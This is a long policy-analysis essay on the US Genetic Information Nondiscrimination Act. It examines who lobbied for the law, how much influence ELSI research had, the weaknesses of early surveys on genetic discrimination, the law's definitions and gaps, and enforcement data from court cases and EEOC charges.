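On the other side, more than 500 organisations had signed letters supporting the bill by the mid-2000s. The Genetic Alliance, an umbrella body for over 600 groups, took part in the negotiations for years, and the Coalition for Genetic Fairness campaigned for the bill. These groups could present people with a personal stake in it. Heidi Williams told a federal advisory committee in 2004 that an insurer had refused to cover her two children because they carried the gene for alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, which can damage the lungs. Slaughter retold the story in the House. Williams would have had this grievance even if the government had never funded ethics research.

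Companies including Affymetrix, Genzyme and Millennium Pharmaceuticals also supported the law, and the Congressional Research Service (2004) listed researchers and the medical products industry among the backers of the Senate bill. They needed people to take genetic tests and join studies, but many people were refusing. A Senate committee reported in 2007 that more than a third of those eligible for one testing programme had declined, most often because they worried about their health insurance. The prospect of more testing and research gave legislators with little interest in a new civil rights law another reason to vote for it. Biggert, for example, said the bill would "accelerate research" and save money on health care.

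Testing companies would have had the same interest without an ELSI programme, though they might have had less evidence of public fear to show Congress. The programme deserves only part of the credit for that evidence. Two of the surveys that supporters quoted, from 2004 and 2007, came from the Genetics and Public Policy Center at Johns Hopkins University, which had support from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a private foundation. The centre's director, Kathy Hudson, was lead author of the 1995 insurance recommendations. She and her co-author Karen Rothenberg testified to the House in 2007. So after the Working Group closed, some of the people who had written its recommendations kept promoting them, partly with private money.

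As director of the genome institute, Francis Collins was responsible for the ELSI grants. He also co-wrote the 1995 paper and testified to Congress repeatedly. I.M. Matters calls his arguments "of singular importance" to the law, though it does so in a farewell tribute. In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Hudson, Holohan and Collins (2008) thank legislators, their staffs and advocates such as the Coalition for Genetic Fairness. Their thanks do not mention ELSI research, although two of the three had helped write the programme's recommendations. Officials have good reasons to let politicians take the credit, so the omission is only slight evidence against the research's influence.

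Not all of Collins's lobbying should be counted as an effect of ELSI. Any director of the genome institute would have needed volunteers for its studies and wanted the public to trust genetic tests, so Collins would probably have asked Congress for a law without the programme. ELSI contributed a workshop, several expert co-authors and a set of recommendations he could pass on.

### Two employers that tested their workers

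Supporters of the bill often cited two legal cases. In *Norman-Bloodsaw v. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory*, employees sued a California laboratory that had tested their blood and urine for syphilis, pregnancy and the sickle-cell trait without telling them. A federal appeals court rejected their disability claims in 1998 but revived their claims about race, sex and privacy, which a lower court had dismissed as filed too late. The parties settled the next year for $2.2 million.

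In the second case, the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway secretly tested employees for a genetic predisposition to carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful nerve condition of the wrist, after they complained that their work was causing it. The EEOC sued under the disability act, and the company settled in 2002, also for $2.2 million.

Neither case could have put genetic discrimination on the agenda, because Slaughter's first bill and the workshop on employment both came before the 1998 ruling in Norman-Bloodsaw. That ruling could have helped Slaughter add employment to her bill in 1999, but the railway tests became public only later. The cases were more useful for winning votes, because they gave supporters real employers and named victims to cite. Gary Avary, who worked for the railway, testified to a House subcommittee in 2001, and Congress cited Norman-Bloodsaw in GINA's findings.

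But opponents could use the same cases. Burton Fishman, the employers' lawyer, told the House that the railway case showed existing law could "resolve the matter completely". Supporters could answer that a settlement sets no precedent. When Congress passed GINA, no court had ruled on whether the disability act covered a genetic predisposition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* (2015).

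### State laws before and beside the programme

Some genetic discrimination laws are much older than ELSI. People with the sickle-cell trait carry one copy of the gene for sickle-cell anaemia and are usually healthy. Most carriers in the United States are Black. In the early 1970s, state governments began screening Black Americans for the gene, often without giving them a choice, and some employers and insurers rejected carriers. Congress responded in 1972 by withholding federal money from states whose testing was not voluntary.

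The North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Prohibit Discrimination in Employment* (1975) made it illegal to refuse to hire or to dismiss a worker for having sickle-cell trait. Two weeks later, the assembly's *An Act to Prohibit Discrimination in Provisions of Life Insurance* (1975) stopped life insurers from rejecting carriers or charging them more, a protection that GINA does not give anyone. Florida passed a similar employment law in 1978, which was still in the Florida Statutes as *Employment discrimination on basis of sickle-cell trait prohibited* (2012). Reilly was therefore wrong to write that for decades before 1989 no legislator in the country had introduced a bill to control the use of genetic information.

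ELSI research cannot have caused laws that came fifteen years before it. But those laws covered one trait, and legislators passed them after the harm had started. They are good evidence that legislators could recognise genetic discrimination without help from ethicists, but weaker evidence that legislators would have banned it for every gene before it caused harm.

Wisconsin's 1991 law is closer to GINA, since it restricted health insurers' use of genetic tests in general. Its wording can't have come from the Working Group's insurance task force, which the group only set up that year. Its definition also differs from that of the 1995 workshop, which included gene products and inherited characteristics. The Wisconsin Statutes' *Restrictions on use of genetic test results* (2017) defines a genetic test as one that uses DNA "extracted from an individual's cells", which leaves out family history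 and tests on proteins.

The Working Group could still have influenced the law informally, because it had been meeting since 1989 and its members could have talked to people in Wisconsin. The state's legislature keeps its drafting files, so a researcher could find out who asked for the bill. Until somebody does, the law was most likely independent of ELSI research, though publicity about the genome project may have influenced it.

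Ohio followed in 1993, and California and Colorado in 1994, all before the workshop. By January 2008, Roberts reports, 48 states had some restriction on health insurers and 34 on employers. These laws gave Congress precedents, but they also let the employers' coalition argue that no federal law was needed. They had one gap that only Congress could close, because federal law prevents states from regulating the health plans that employers pay for themselves. More than half of insured Americans were in such plans.

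The programme does deserve credit in Oregon. Reilly reports that the state based a 1995 law on the ELSI-funded model Genetic Privacy Act. Bills that drew on the model made tissue samples the property of the person tested, although pathologists had freely used discarded samples for a century. A clause that unusual is hard to explain unless legislators borrowed it from the model. New Jersey's legislature passed a similar bill in 1996, but Governor Christine Whitman vetoed it after drug companies protested, and later signed a version without the property clause.

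### Policy windows and slow influence

Two theories from political science and sociology help explain why researchers might shape a bill's text but have little effect on when it passes. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy, and divided policymaking into three streams that run mostly independently. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, including elections, public mood and organised interests. Occasionally an event opens a "policy window", and a determined advocate can attach an existing proposal to a problem that politicians want to solve.

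If Kingdon is right, GINA's text should have existed long before it passed, politics should have decided when it passed, and researchers should have influenced the proposals more than the agenda. The record fits all three expectations. Slaughter had a full draft by 1995, and the 2006 election opened the policy window that led to GINA's passage. HIPAA had been an earlier, smaller window, through which some language on genetics became law in 1996.

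Kingdon's theory is easier to apply afterwards than to test, because the clearest sign that a policy window was open is that a law passed. In 2005 the bill had a committed sponsor, majority support in the House and a president willing to sign it, so someone using the theory could reasonably have predicted that it would pass. Asking who could block a vote was more useful for this bill.

Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how officials use research, described a slower kind of influence in *Research for Policy's Sake* (1977). She found that officials seldom act on the results of a single study. Ideas from many studies reach them indirectly over years and change what they regard as a problem, which Weiss called the "enlightenment" function of research. If Weiss is right, legislators will adopt researchers' concepts without being able to name the source, and may not adopt the remedy researchers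 prefer.

A background paper by the Congressional Research Service (2005) refers to the ELSI programme and cites both the 1995 insurance recommendations and Annas's account of the model act, so this work was still reaching congressional staff a decade later. The citations don't show that it persuaded anyone.

The mismatch over remedies is clearer. Rothstein writes in *Genetic Exceptionalism and Legislative Pragmatism* that most commentators warned legislators against laws for genetic information alone, "but to no avail". They argued that nearly every disease has some genetic component, that medical records mix genetic and other information, and that protecting only one kind is hard to justify. Rothstein had been an author of the 1997 workplace recommendations. In 1993, the Working Group's own task force had wanted rules covering all health information. Legislators accepted that genetic discrimination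 was a problem but chose the narrower remedy, in many cases probably because a broader one had little chance of passing.

Weiss's theory has its own weakness, because almost any law can be attributed to ideas that nobody remembers learning. North Carolina's legislators saw the same kind of problem in 1975, before there was an ELSI literature to absorb. Weiss also accepted that oversimplified ideas can spread the same way as sound ones. Scholars wrote at length about the dangers of genetic discrimination, newspapers repeated their warnings, and the law's supporters then told Congress that public fear was holding back research. If the warnings caused some of that fear, the scholarship helped win votes partly by creating the problem that the law was supposed to solve.

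### Whether to judge ELSI by laws at all

Some defenders of the ELSI programme would reject judging it by the laws it produced. They would judge it by whether doctors, officials and the public understood genetics better because of it. Weiss's theory supports them, as does the grant reviewers' warning in 2000 that conceptual work is hard to link to policy. Counting statutes would favour research that supports what legislators already want, and would give no credit for persuading them to drop a bad bill.

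A harsher view is that the programme could not show a direct effect on policy because its founders designed it not to have one. The budget supports this view better than Watson's reported remark, the best-known evidence, because the protected share went to academics who had no duty to advise anyone.

The harsher view describes the grants quite well, but not the Working Group or the genome centre's policy staff, who did try to influence officials and legislators. If ELSI's defenders are right that laws are the wrong measure of the programme, then GINA is not evidence of its success either, and the programme's histories should stop citing it.

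### How much credit the research deserves

Congress would probably have banned genetic discrimination at about the same time even without ELSI research. The grades below are judgments about GINA, except where they mention the states.

| Effect | Credit due to ELSI | Likely course without it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the issue on the agenda | Small | The genome project, the breast cancer gene and the states' own laws would still have brought it to Congress, perhaps a little later | Moderate |
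| Supplying the text | Large for the 1995 bill and Oregon's law, moderate for GINA | Similar bans, with different definitions and probably less protection for people who only ask about a test | High for the 1995 bill, moderate for GINA |
| Winning votes | Small to moderate | Patients, companies and researchers would have made most of the same case, with less expert support | Low |
| Setting the date | Close to none | The House leadership, the 2006 election and Coburn's hold would have mattered just as much | High |

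The grade for votes is the least certain, because Collins, Hudson and Rothenberg argued for the bill for over a decade and nobody recorded whose minds they changed. They would deserve more credit if members' papers showed that the early cosponsors signed on after hearing from them. But a majority of the House supported the bill by 2004, and more votes after that could not have made House leaders schedule it.

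## Writing a law against a harm that has rarely happened

GINA's supporters spent more than a decade winning votes for a ban on something that few people could prove had happened to them. Legislators who ban an established practice can study how it works, whom it hurts and how offenders hide it, but GINA's drafters had to guess at much of this. Their evidence was a few lawsuits, stories told at hearings, and three surveys of people with genetic conditions in the family.

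### What the early surveys counted

Billings, Kohn and colleagues (1992), in *Discrimination as a consequence of genetic testing*, investigated whether genetic discrimination existed. According to Garfinkel (1991), in *Insurers Take an Interest in Genetic Findings*, they advertised in a medical journal and wrote to 1,119 genetics professionals, asking for cases unrelated to physical disability. Nearly 60 people replied, and about half of the replies described cases that met the criteria. DeWeese reports that the 29 cases the team evaluated contained 41 incidents, 32 of them over insurance and seven over jobs. One man lost a job offer because he carried a single copy of the gene for Gaucher's disease, though the disease only affects people who inherit a faulty copy from both parents.

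The team found its cases by advertising for victims of genetic discrimination. It had no count of people with the same genes whom insurers had treated normally, so nobody can turn the 41 incidents into a rate. But the team was asking whether such discrimination happened at all, and one sound case is enough to show that it did. Insurers complained that they couldn't check the reports because Billings kept the respondents' names confidential. Robert Pokorski, who chaired a life insurers' committee on genetic testing, said the incidents were probably "isolated cases", which is not a denial that they happened.

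Geller and colleagues, in *Individual, Family, and Societal Dimensions of Genetic Discrimination* (1996), sent 27,790 questionnaires to people at risk of a genetic condition and to parents of children with one. Of the 917 who replied, 455 reported some form of discrimination. The survey cannot show how common discrimination was among all the people contacted. The share was about 1.6 percent if everyone who had experienced discrimination replied, but close to 50 percent if people's experience had no effect on whether they replied.

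The third survey, by Virginia Lapham and colleagues at Georgetown University, had the same weakness. *Genetic discrimination* (Sternberg, 1996) reports that the team sought volunteers from more than 100 support groups with 585,000 members between them, and 332 people agreed to take part. That is fewer than one member in 1,700, and people with a grievance had more reason to come forward. In the telephone interviews, which BioWorld describes as confidential, 25 percent believed that they or an affected relative had been refused life insurance because of a genetic disorder, and 22 percent believed the same of health insurance. Thirteen percent believed that someone in the family had lost or been refused a job because of the disorder. Even with a random sample, the survey could not have measured the rate of discrimination per person, because each volunteer answered for a family. A spokesman for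 the health insurers also objected that the researchers had measured perceived discrimination, and Kathy Hudson, then at the genome centre, was careful to say only what people "believe".

Lapham's volunteers could report their own behaviour more reliably than insurers' reasons for rejecting them. Nine percent said they had refused a genetic test because they feared discrimination, and 18 percent said they had withheld genetic information from an insurer.

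Some claims became stronger as people repeated them. Roberts describes a survey in which doctors and genetic counsellors knew of 582 people who had been refused "employment or insurance", a number the researchers called modest relative to the total number of patients. *Genetic Data and Civil Rights* (Ajunwa, 2016) appears to cite the same survey, but reports that more than 580 people were turned down for jobs.

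Many of the reported cases also involved people who already had signs of disease. Billings told Garfinkel that the respondents had "very, very minor manifestations" of disease. In 2004, a mother told a federal advisory committee that her dental insurer would not pay for dentures for her son, who had a genetic disorder that leaves people with missing teeth. Roberts points out that the insurer was responding to the boy's condition, not to a prediction about him, so GINA would not have helped.

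### The case for acting early

Roberts argues that GINA was the first pre-emptive antidiscrimination statute in American history. Congress had previously passed four major laws against discrimination at work, one covering race and sex, one covering age, and two covering disability. Each responded to exclusion that legislators could already document. When senators debated the Civil Rights Act, for example, they cited the 1962 unemployment rate, which was 124 percent higher for nonwhite workers than for white workers. By contrast, Roberts found three federal claims of genetic discrimination. Two were the Berkeley and railway cases. In the third, Terri Sergeant lost her job managing an insurance office after she was diagnosed with alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency.

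GINA's findings present forced sterilisation and the sickle-cell screening of the 1970s as a history of genetic discrimination. Roberts replies that GINA instead targeted the use of modern test results by insurers and employers. By that description, GINA did address a harm that had rarely happened, and some sponsors were proud of this. Senator James Jeffords urged Congress to take the "rare opportunity to be ahead of the curve".

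Supporters gave two reasons for banning genetic discrimination. They argued that people were avoiding tests and studies for fear the results would be used against them, so a ban would help both patients and research. *U.S. Public Opinion on Uses of Genetic Information and Genetic Discrimination* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2007) reports that 92 percent of Americans surveyed that year were wary that their genetic information could be used in ways that harmed them. Supporters also argued that it is unfair to penalise people for genes they did not choose and cannot change. The first argument can hold even if no insurer has ever misused a test, but it requires evidence that fear changes what people do. The second requires a reason to think that insurers or employers would discriminate if the law let them, whether or not patients are afraid.

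Roberts also saw practical advantages in acting early. Insurers and employers had few established practices to give up, so complying would cost them little. And because most people had never taken a genetic test, there was no recognised group of "genetically disadvantaged" people for others to look down on.

The small number of documented cases probably also made GINA harder to enforce against states. States are generally immune from private suits for damages. Congress can lift that immunity to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, but the Supreme Court requires evidence that states have been violating the Constitution. In 2001 the court decided that Congress had not shown enough violations even for disability discrimination, which had a much longer history. Roberts concluded that GINA would probably fail the same test, which would leave state employees unable to sue for damages.

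### Fear, speculation and special treatment

Burton Fishman, the employers' lawyer, told Congress that "fear should not be the predicate for federal legislation." If the fear was groundless, the government could have tried to correct it without creating a new kind of lawsuit. Supporters replied that a woman who refuses a BRCA test out of groundless fear still loses the chance to catch a cancer early. They also replied that the fear was not entirely groundless. In a 2008 Georgetown study that Roberts cites, insurers considered 92 hypothetical applications, and in seven of them said they would refuse cover, charge more or exclude some conditions because of a genetic test. Seven is a small number, but the answers came from the people who would make the decisions, so they are better evidence of what insurers would do than any survey of volunteers.

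The argument that fear of discrimination keeps people from getting tested supports a law only if the law reduces that fear. Roberts notes that some people who cite discrimination as their reason for avoiding a test may just not want to know the result, and that a new law can suggest that the danger is greater than it is. Research on the earlier state laws found that the publicity around them had increased fear.

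In 2001 the law professor Mark Hall made a different objection, that drafting a law ahead of a problem is difficult because "you don't fully know the dimensions of the problem". Roberts answers with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's principle that governments should take precautions when the possible harm is serious and the precaution is cheap. This is a fair reason to pass some law, but it doesn't help a drafter choose the definitions and remedies.

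The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized this way of thinking more broadly in *If and Then* (2007), an essay about the ethics of nanotechnology. Nordmann argued that speculative ethics starts by claiming that if a technology could one day do a certain thing, society would face a certain problem. The writer then drops the "if" and treats the problem as one that already demands a response. Because people have limited attention for ethical questions, the imagined problem displaces real ones.

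Some of GINA's advocates argued this way. Carolina Hinestrosa, a breast cancer survivor, told the advisory committee in 2004 that genetic discrimination was "a real and growing problem". As her own example, she said she had declined a test because the result might one day be used against her daughter. Ajunwa describes the plot of *Gattaca*, a 1997 film in which people without engineered genes can get only menial work, and calls it "no longer far from reality", citing some gene-editing experiments on embryos.

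The sponsors were usually more careful. Slaughter asked Congress not to wait until "hundreds or thousands of people" had become victims, acknowledging that this had not yet happened. The step from "if" to "then" was also much shorter than in most writing about nanotechnology, because laboratories already sold genetic tests and insurers already set prices by people's health. Nordmann's point about attention is harder to answer. While insurers were openly refusing people who were already sick, Congress spent years on a bill that did nothing for them.

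That complaint leads to genetic exceptionalism, the view that genetic information needs different rules from other medical information. Rothstein, who rejects it, goes through seven arguments in its favour. Genetic information predicts illness and affects relatives and future children, but a family history of tuberculosis can also predict illness and affect relatives. Genetic information carries stigma, but special laws may reinforce the stigma, and they encourage the public to think that genes are unique. HIV and mental illness also have special rules, but clerks can find those entries in a medical record fairly easily. Genetic information is harder to separate because genes play some part in almost every disease. The fairness justification also applies to risks that are not genetic. People do not choose what they were exposed to in the womb either, and GINA does not protect someone whose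 cancer risk comes from that exposure.

The seventh argument is that a broader law had little political chance of passing. Rothstein accepts that legislators may sometimes reasonably settle for a partial law, but warns that the public may rely on a weak law, and that legislators may decide they have dealt with the problem and delay a better one. In health insurance, at least, GINA does not seem to have delayed a better law for long, since the Affordable Care Act followed less than two years later.

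### What counts as genetic information

A law that covers only genetic information must define it, and Rothstein thought every definition was either too narrow or too broad. A definition limited to DNA results would let an insurer reject a healthy man because his father has Huntington's disease. If the definition also included family history, insurers could no longer ask a question they had asked for generations.

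Congress chose the broad definition of genetic information, borrowing heavily from Clinton's executive order. Under GINA, a person's genetic information includes their own genetic tests, their relatives' genetic tests, and any disease that has appeared in a relative. A genetic test is an analysis of DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites that detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes. Routine measures such as cholesterol levels don't count as genetic tests.

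GINA protects genetic information even if it doesn't predict anything. Some members of Congress wanted to limit the law to predictive information, but the broader text survived (Areheart and Roberts, 2019, *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy*). Read literally, it covers a DNA test that only reveals ancestry and a relative's disease that has no genetic cause. The regulations for the employment title count adopted children as family, so an adopted child's illness is part of the parent's genetic information even though the two share no recent ancestry. This looks odd biologically, but it spares employers and courts from arguing over which diseases are hereditary.

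The law's definition of genetic information leaves out a person's own disease once it has appeared. The employment title excludes it in a separate section. The insurance title has much the same effect because its definition of a genetic test omits protein and metabolite tests directly related to an illness that a doctor could already detect. Workers who were already sick had to rely on the Americans with Disabilities Act, and sick insurance applicants had very little legal protection in 2008.

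Take a woman who carries a harmful BRCA1 variant. The table follows her through four situations.

| Her situation | Health insurer | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Her mother has had breast cancer, and she has taken no test | May not refuse her or charge more because of the family history | May not ask about the family history or act on it |
| She tests positive and is healthy | May not refuse her or charge more because of the result | May not dismiss her because of the result |
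| She is still healthy and has preventive surgery | May not use the result | May not use the result, but can say it acted on her absence or performance |
| She develops breast cancer | GINA allowed a higher price for the cancer but not for the variant; the Affordable Care Act later barred both | GINA covers dismissal because of the variant; the disability act covers dismissal because of the cancer |

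The third row resembles the case of Pamela Fink in Connecticut. Fink was healthy but carried a variant of BRCA2, a related gene, and had both breasts removed as a precaution. Her employer fired her a few months later, in 2010. Fink said she had been an exemplary employee and got her first bad review after the mastectomy. She complained to the EEOC and later settled, so no court decided whether she was fired because of the gene, the surgery or her work.

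The fourth row is harder still, because an employer that knows about both the cancer and the variant may have acted on either, and the woman has to work out which law protects her. When GINA passed, a worker who was diagnosed risked moving from strong protection to weak protection, until Congress widened the disability act that September. The woman's diagnosis is also protected information for her daughter, because it is a disease in a relative.

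### Asking, using and suing

An employer can break GINA by asking for genetic information, even if the applicant refuses to answer. This rule addresses a problem of proof. Karen Rothenberg and Sharon Terry, head of the Genetic Alliance, had argued that genetic discrimination looked rare partly because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason. Roberts replied that a new law cannot help people who do not know they are victims. That is true of a ban on using genetic information, but less true of a ban on asking for it, because applicants can see a question about their parents' illnesses on a form.

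Congress had to add exceptions so that ordinary conversation would not be illegal. An employer does not break the law by overhearing that a worker's mother died of breast cancer, or by reading it in an obituary. Employers may also collect genetic information to monitor the effects of toxic substances, or through wellness programmes if the worker agrees in writing.

Medical records were a bigger gap. Rothstein had warned that under the state laws, employers could still require anyone with a conditional job offer to release their whole medical record. A clinic that received a request for only the nongenetic parts often sent everything, because picking out the family history took too long. Under GINA's broad definition of genetic information, clinics had even more to remove.

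Workers can sue under GINA's employment title, but the insurance title creates no right to sue of its own. Congress wrote the insurance title as a set of amendments to existing insurance laws, and Areheart and Roberts write that most of those laws don't let individuals sue. The Departments of Labor, Treasury, and Health and Human Services are mainly responsible for enforcing it. Amending existing laws spared Congress from building a separate system beside HIPAA, but it left out the right to sue that Slaughter's 1995 bill, which covered only health insurance, had included.

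The difference matters more because of the firewall that ended Senator Coburn's hold. If a health plan run by an employer misuses a worker's family history, the worker cannot sue under the employment title. The EEOC has read the firewall narrowly. In its view, firing someone to save on health costs is an employment decision, so the worker can still sue under that title.

### Neutral practices and a commission that never met

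GINA rules out disparate-impact claims, so a worker cannot use it to challenge a neutral practice without proving intent to discriminate. It would probably not have changed the result of *EEOC v. Woodbridge*, a case decided before GINA was passed. The company gave job applicants a nerve test meant to detect a tendency to carpal tunnel syndrome, and 19 of them lost their offers. The tendency could have been inherited, but the test did not examine anyone's genes. The EEOC sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act and lost.

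Ajunwa argues that Congress should allow claims without proof of intent to discriminate, as it does in other employment discrimination laws. She adds that requiring such proof is inconsistent, because the EEOC does not require proof that an employer acquired genetic information deliberately. But these claims would be hard to prove. Showing that a practice harms carriers of a gene requires knowing which applicants carry it, and GINA forbids employers to collect that information. Ajunwa's strongest examples involve neutral tests that produce racial disparities, and the Civil Rights Act already covers many of those.

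Congress put off deciding whether to allow disparate-impact claims under GINA. The clause reproduced in Justia's *Disparate impact* (2020) calls for a Genetic Nondiscrimination Study Commission to be set up on 21 May 2014, six years after GINA became law. Its eight members were to review the science and advise Congress on whether to allow such claims. Ajunwa found in 2016 that Congress had still not set up the commission. *Disparate Impacts and GINA*, written about ten years after the law passed, reports no sign that anyone had appointed the members or begun the work. PolicyRisk's *Disparate impact* shows that the requirement was still in the US Code in April 2026.

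Congressional leaders and senior committee members each had to appoint someone to the commission, but they faced no penalty if they didn't. The ban on disparate-impact claims had no end date, so it stayed in force if Congress did nothing, which suited employers. If the drafters had made the ban expire in 2015 unless Congress renewed it, employers would have had a reason to demand that the commission meet.

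### The insurance GINA left out

GINA does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, though the early surveys gave no reason to leave these out. Lapham's volunteers complained about life insurance more often than about health insurance or jobs, and the insurance incidents in the Billings study included life and disability policies. Phil Hardt, who had Huntington's disease, told the 2004 committee that an insurer had refused him long-term care cover, and that his daughter had been told she could buy life insurance only if she tested negative.

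There was a principled case for treating these products differently. People need health insurance to get medical care, while Rothstein thought society might reasonably decide that nobody has a basic right to life insurance, or at least to a large policy. Insurers also worry that people with a bad test result will buy unusually large policies while everyone else's premiums stay the same. Some states have since restricted life insurers anyway.

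The omission is harder to reconcile with the research justification, which depends on people feeling safe enough to take a test. GINA gave a healthy woman considering a BRCA test some assurance about her health insurance and her job, but because it did not cover life insurance, she still had good reason to buy a policy before taking the test.

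## Measuring whether the genetic laws worked

Supporters of the genetic laws promised that insurers and employers would not act on genetic information, and that people would stop avoiding genetic tests for fear that companies would use the results against them. Researchers have checked the first promise by studying what companies do and what happens when workers complain, and the second through surveys of patients and doctors.

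### Insurers with and without a law

The best evidence on insurers' conduct comes from a study of state laws funded by the genome institute. In 1997 the institute gave a grant to Wake Forest University, where the law professor Mark Hall worked with the genetic epidemiologist Stephen Rich. According to the NIH summary of the grant, the team planned to compare three states that restricted health insurers' use of genetic information with three similar states that did not. They would interview insurers, regulators, insurance agents, patient groups and clinicians, and observe agents at work. They wanted to know whether the laws helped people at genetic risk get coverage, whether insurers had found ways around the laws, and whether patients were more willing to take genetic tests where a law protected them.

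The victim surveys of the early 1990s had no comparison group, so they could show that discrimination happened but not whether a law changed anything. Hall and Rich could compare insurers in states with and without these laws, and in the same state before and after a law took effect.

*Laws Restricting Health Insurers' Use of Genetic Information* presented the main results in the *American Journal of Human Genetics* in 2000. It reported almost no well-documented case of a health insurer asking for or using a healthy person's genetic test result. This was true before and after the laws, and in states with and without them.

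Hall and Rich also tested the market by asking about cover for invented customers. In one version, described in Health Progress in 2001, the customer was an employer with one worker who carried a BRCA1 mutation and another who had diabetes. About 85 percent of the insurance agents said they would have no problem writing a group policy for the company. The other 15 percent said cover was available but might cost more. Their answers don't show that the mutation would raise the price, because the diabetes alone could have done so. Asking about a second company, with the diabetic worker but no carrier, would have separated the effect of the mutation from that of the diabetes.

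A result like this makes commercial sense. An insurer that expects to keep a customer for a few years gains little by predicting an illness that may be twenty years off, and in the 1990s very few healthy applicants had a test result to hide. In the later Georgetown study, a test result counted against the applicant in only seven of 92 hypothetical applications, which is roughly consistent with the earlier result.

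Hall and Rich still thought the laws had shaped the industry's sense of what was legitimate and made insurers less likely to use genetic information later, even though insurers and agents were only vaguely aware of them. This is plausible but hard to test. An agent who barely knows a law is not obeying it for fear of the penalty, though a lawyer at head office may have read it before approving the application form. At least 34 states had such laws by then, and Health Progress left open whether the laws or public opinion explained the insurers' restraint. Insurers showed the same restraint in states without a law, which is evidence against the laws being the main reason. It does not rule them out, because a company that sells in many states may use one form everywhere and write it to comply with the strictest law.

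### Ten years of court decisions

For employment, Areheart and Roberts tried to count every federal court decision under GINA. They searched two legal databases for the act's name, from November 2009, when the employment title took effect, to June 2018, and found 288 decisions. Some only mentioned the act, while 184 involved a claim under it. About 60 percent of the plaintiffs in those 184 decisions gave no facts that could support their claim. A typical example was a worker with a complaint about race or sex who had sued under every federal discrimination law. Removing these left 77 court orders from 48 cases.

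Even among the 48 cases, many had little to do with genetic prediction. In nine, the worker argued in effect that race, an allergy or an existing illness must be genetic because it has a biological origin. Twenty-six of the plaintiffs had been fired. Few were rejected job applicants, probably because applicants seldom learn why they were turned down. Workers got a favourable result in 12 cases, but seven of those were procedural victories or left the claim undecided.

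Areheart and Roberts report that no case alleged discrimination over a genetic test result, and that they found no plaintiff who had chosen to take a DNA test. Two examples in their footnotes suggest this is slightly too strong. In one, a Pennsylvania woman's employer fired her the day after she had genetic testing, before it could have known the result. In the other, a New Jersey court found no plausible support for the theory that an employer had acted on test results. Workers have occasionally made the accusation, but Areheart and Roberts found no decision in which one proved it.

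Claims of discrimination usually failed because workers could not show that the person who fired them had ever seen their genetic information, or that it had affected the decision. In 2017 a federal appeals court considered the case of a temporary worker whose staffing agency had let her go after she missed a lot of work for breast cancer testing. She said she had told people at work about her family history, but the court wrote that linking the history to her dismissal "would require rank speculation".

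The count also omits many disputes, since most never reach a judge and many that do leave no published opinion. Pamela Fink, who lost her job in Connecticut after preventive surgery, had perhaps the strongest story of any worker under GINA, but she settled. Health insurance has no comparable set of cases to count because individuals mostly cannot sue.

### Charges at the regulator

A worker must file a charge with the EEOC before suing, so charges include many disputes that never become court cases. The EEOC received 201 charges with a GINA claim in fiscal year 2010 and 333 in both 2013 and 2014. This rise, which Ajunwa took as a trend towards more genetic discrimination, had almost entirely reversed by 2017, when there were 206 charges.

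The table's figures for 2016 to 2020 come from the EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data*. For 2023, the number of GINA charges comes from an EEOC report (2025), and the total comes from *EEOC Releases Annual Performance Report for Fiscal Year 2023*.

| Fiscal year | Charges with a GINA claim | All charges | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 238 | 91,503 | 0.26% |
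| 2017 | 206 | 84,254 | 0.24% |
| 2018 | 220 | 76,418 | 0.29% |
| 2019 | 209 | 72,675 | 0.29% |
| 2020 | 440 | 67,448 | 0.65% |
| 2023 | 361 | 81,055 | 0.45% |

The EEOC reports an increase of 79.6 percent from 2010 to 2023. This figure is correct, but it depends on the starting year. The change to 2023 was an 8 percent increase from 2014 and an 18 percent decrease from 2020.

Charges doubled to a record high in 2020, and the figures don't show why. The pandemic may partly explain it. Many employers began asking whether anyone in a worker's household was ill, and GINA's definition of genetic information includes a relative's disease whether or not it is inherited. If those questions caused the increase, it had little to do with genes.

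For comparison, workers filed more than 16,000 charges under the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1993, the EEOC's first full year of enforcing it. In 2023 the EEOC received about 80 disability charges for every GINA charge. Disabled workers had known about their exclusion for decades before the law passed, so many had complaints ready. GINA had no such backlog in its first year, as one would expect of a law passed before the harm was common.

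From 2016 to 2020 the EEOC closed 1,350 charges with a GINA claim. Each year it found no reasonable cause in more than half of them. This finding means the EEOC decided not to investigate further, but it does not certify that the employer obeyed the law. About 19 percent of the charges ended with a benefit for the worker or a finding that the charge had merit. Recoveries totaled roughly $2.8 million over the five years, some of it probably for other claims in the same charges.

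The EEOC has rarely gone to court over GINA. Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Bias Law Has Worked Perfectly, or Maybe Not at All* (2020) counted 12 suits in the act's first decade, none after 2017. Resourceful Finance Pro's *EEOC Recovered Nearly $700M, Prevailed in 97% of Cases in FY 2024* reports that GINA claims appeared in 1.8 percent of the agency's 111 suits that year, or two suits. Mondaq reports no GINA suits in the first half of fiscal year 2026.

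The recent figures reflect the regulator's activity more than employers' conduct. HR Dive reports that the EEOC filed 143 suits of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 and 93 in 2025, the year President Trump fired two commissioners and left the agency without a quorum.

Charges and suits also undercount the people affected. In 2023 the retailer Dollar General paid $1 million to settle an EEOC suit over jobs at an Alabama warehouse. The EEOC alleged that the company's medical examination required applicants to disclose relatives' illnesses, such as cancer, diabetes and heart disease. The agency sued on behalf of 498 people who had to answer, but lawsuit statistics count them as one case. The settlement also covered people who lost job offers because of their own blood pressure or eyesight, so the $1 million wasn't for the GINA claims alone.

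### The warehouse verdict

The most famous GINA case was about a workplace investigation, not disease. Someone had been defecating in a Georgia warehouse run by Atlas Logistics, and the company made two employees give cheek swabs so that it could compare their DNA with the faeces. Neither man's DNA matched. The two men sued, and in 2015 a jury awarded them $2.2 million.

In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics*, the company argued that Congress had medical tests in mind when it wrote GINA, and that a test to identify a culprit should not count. The court followed the wording of the act, which covers an analysis of DNA regardless of its purpose.

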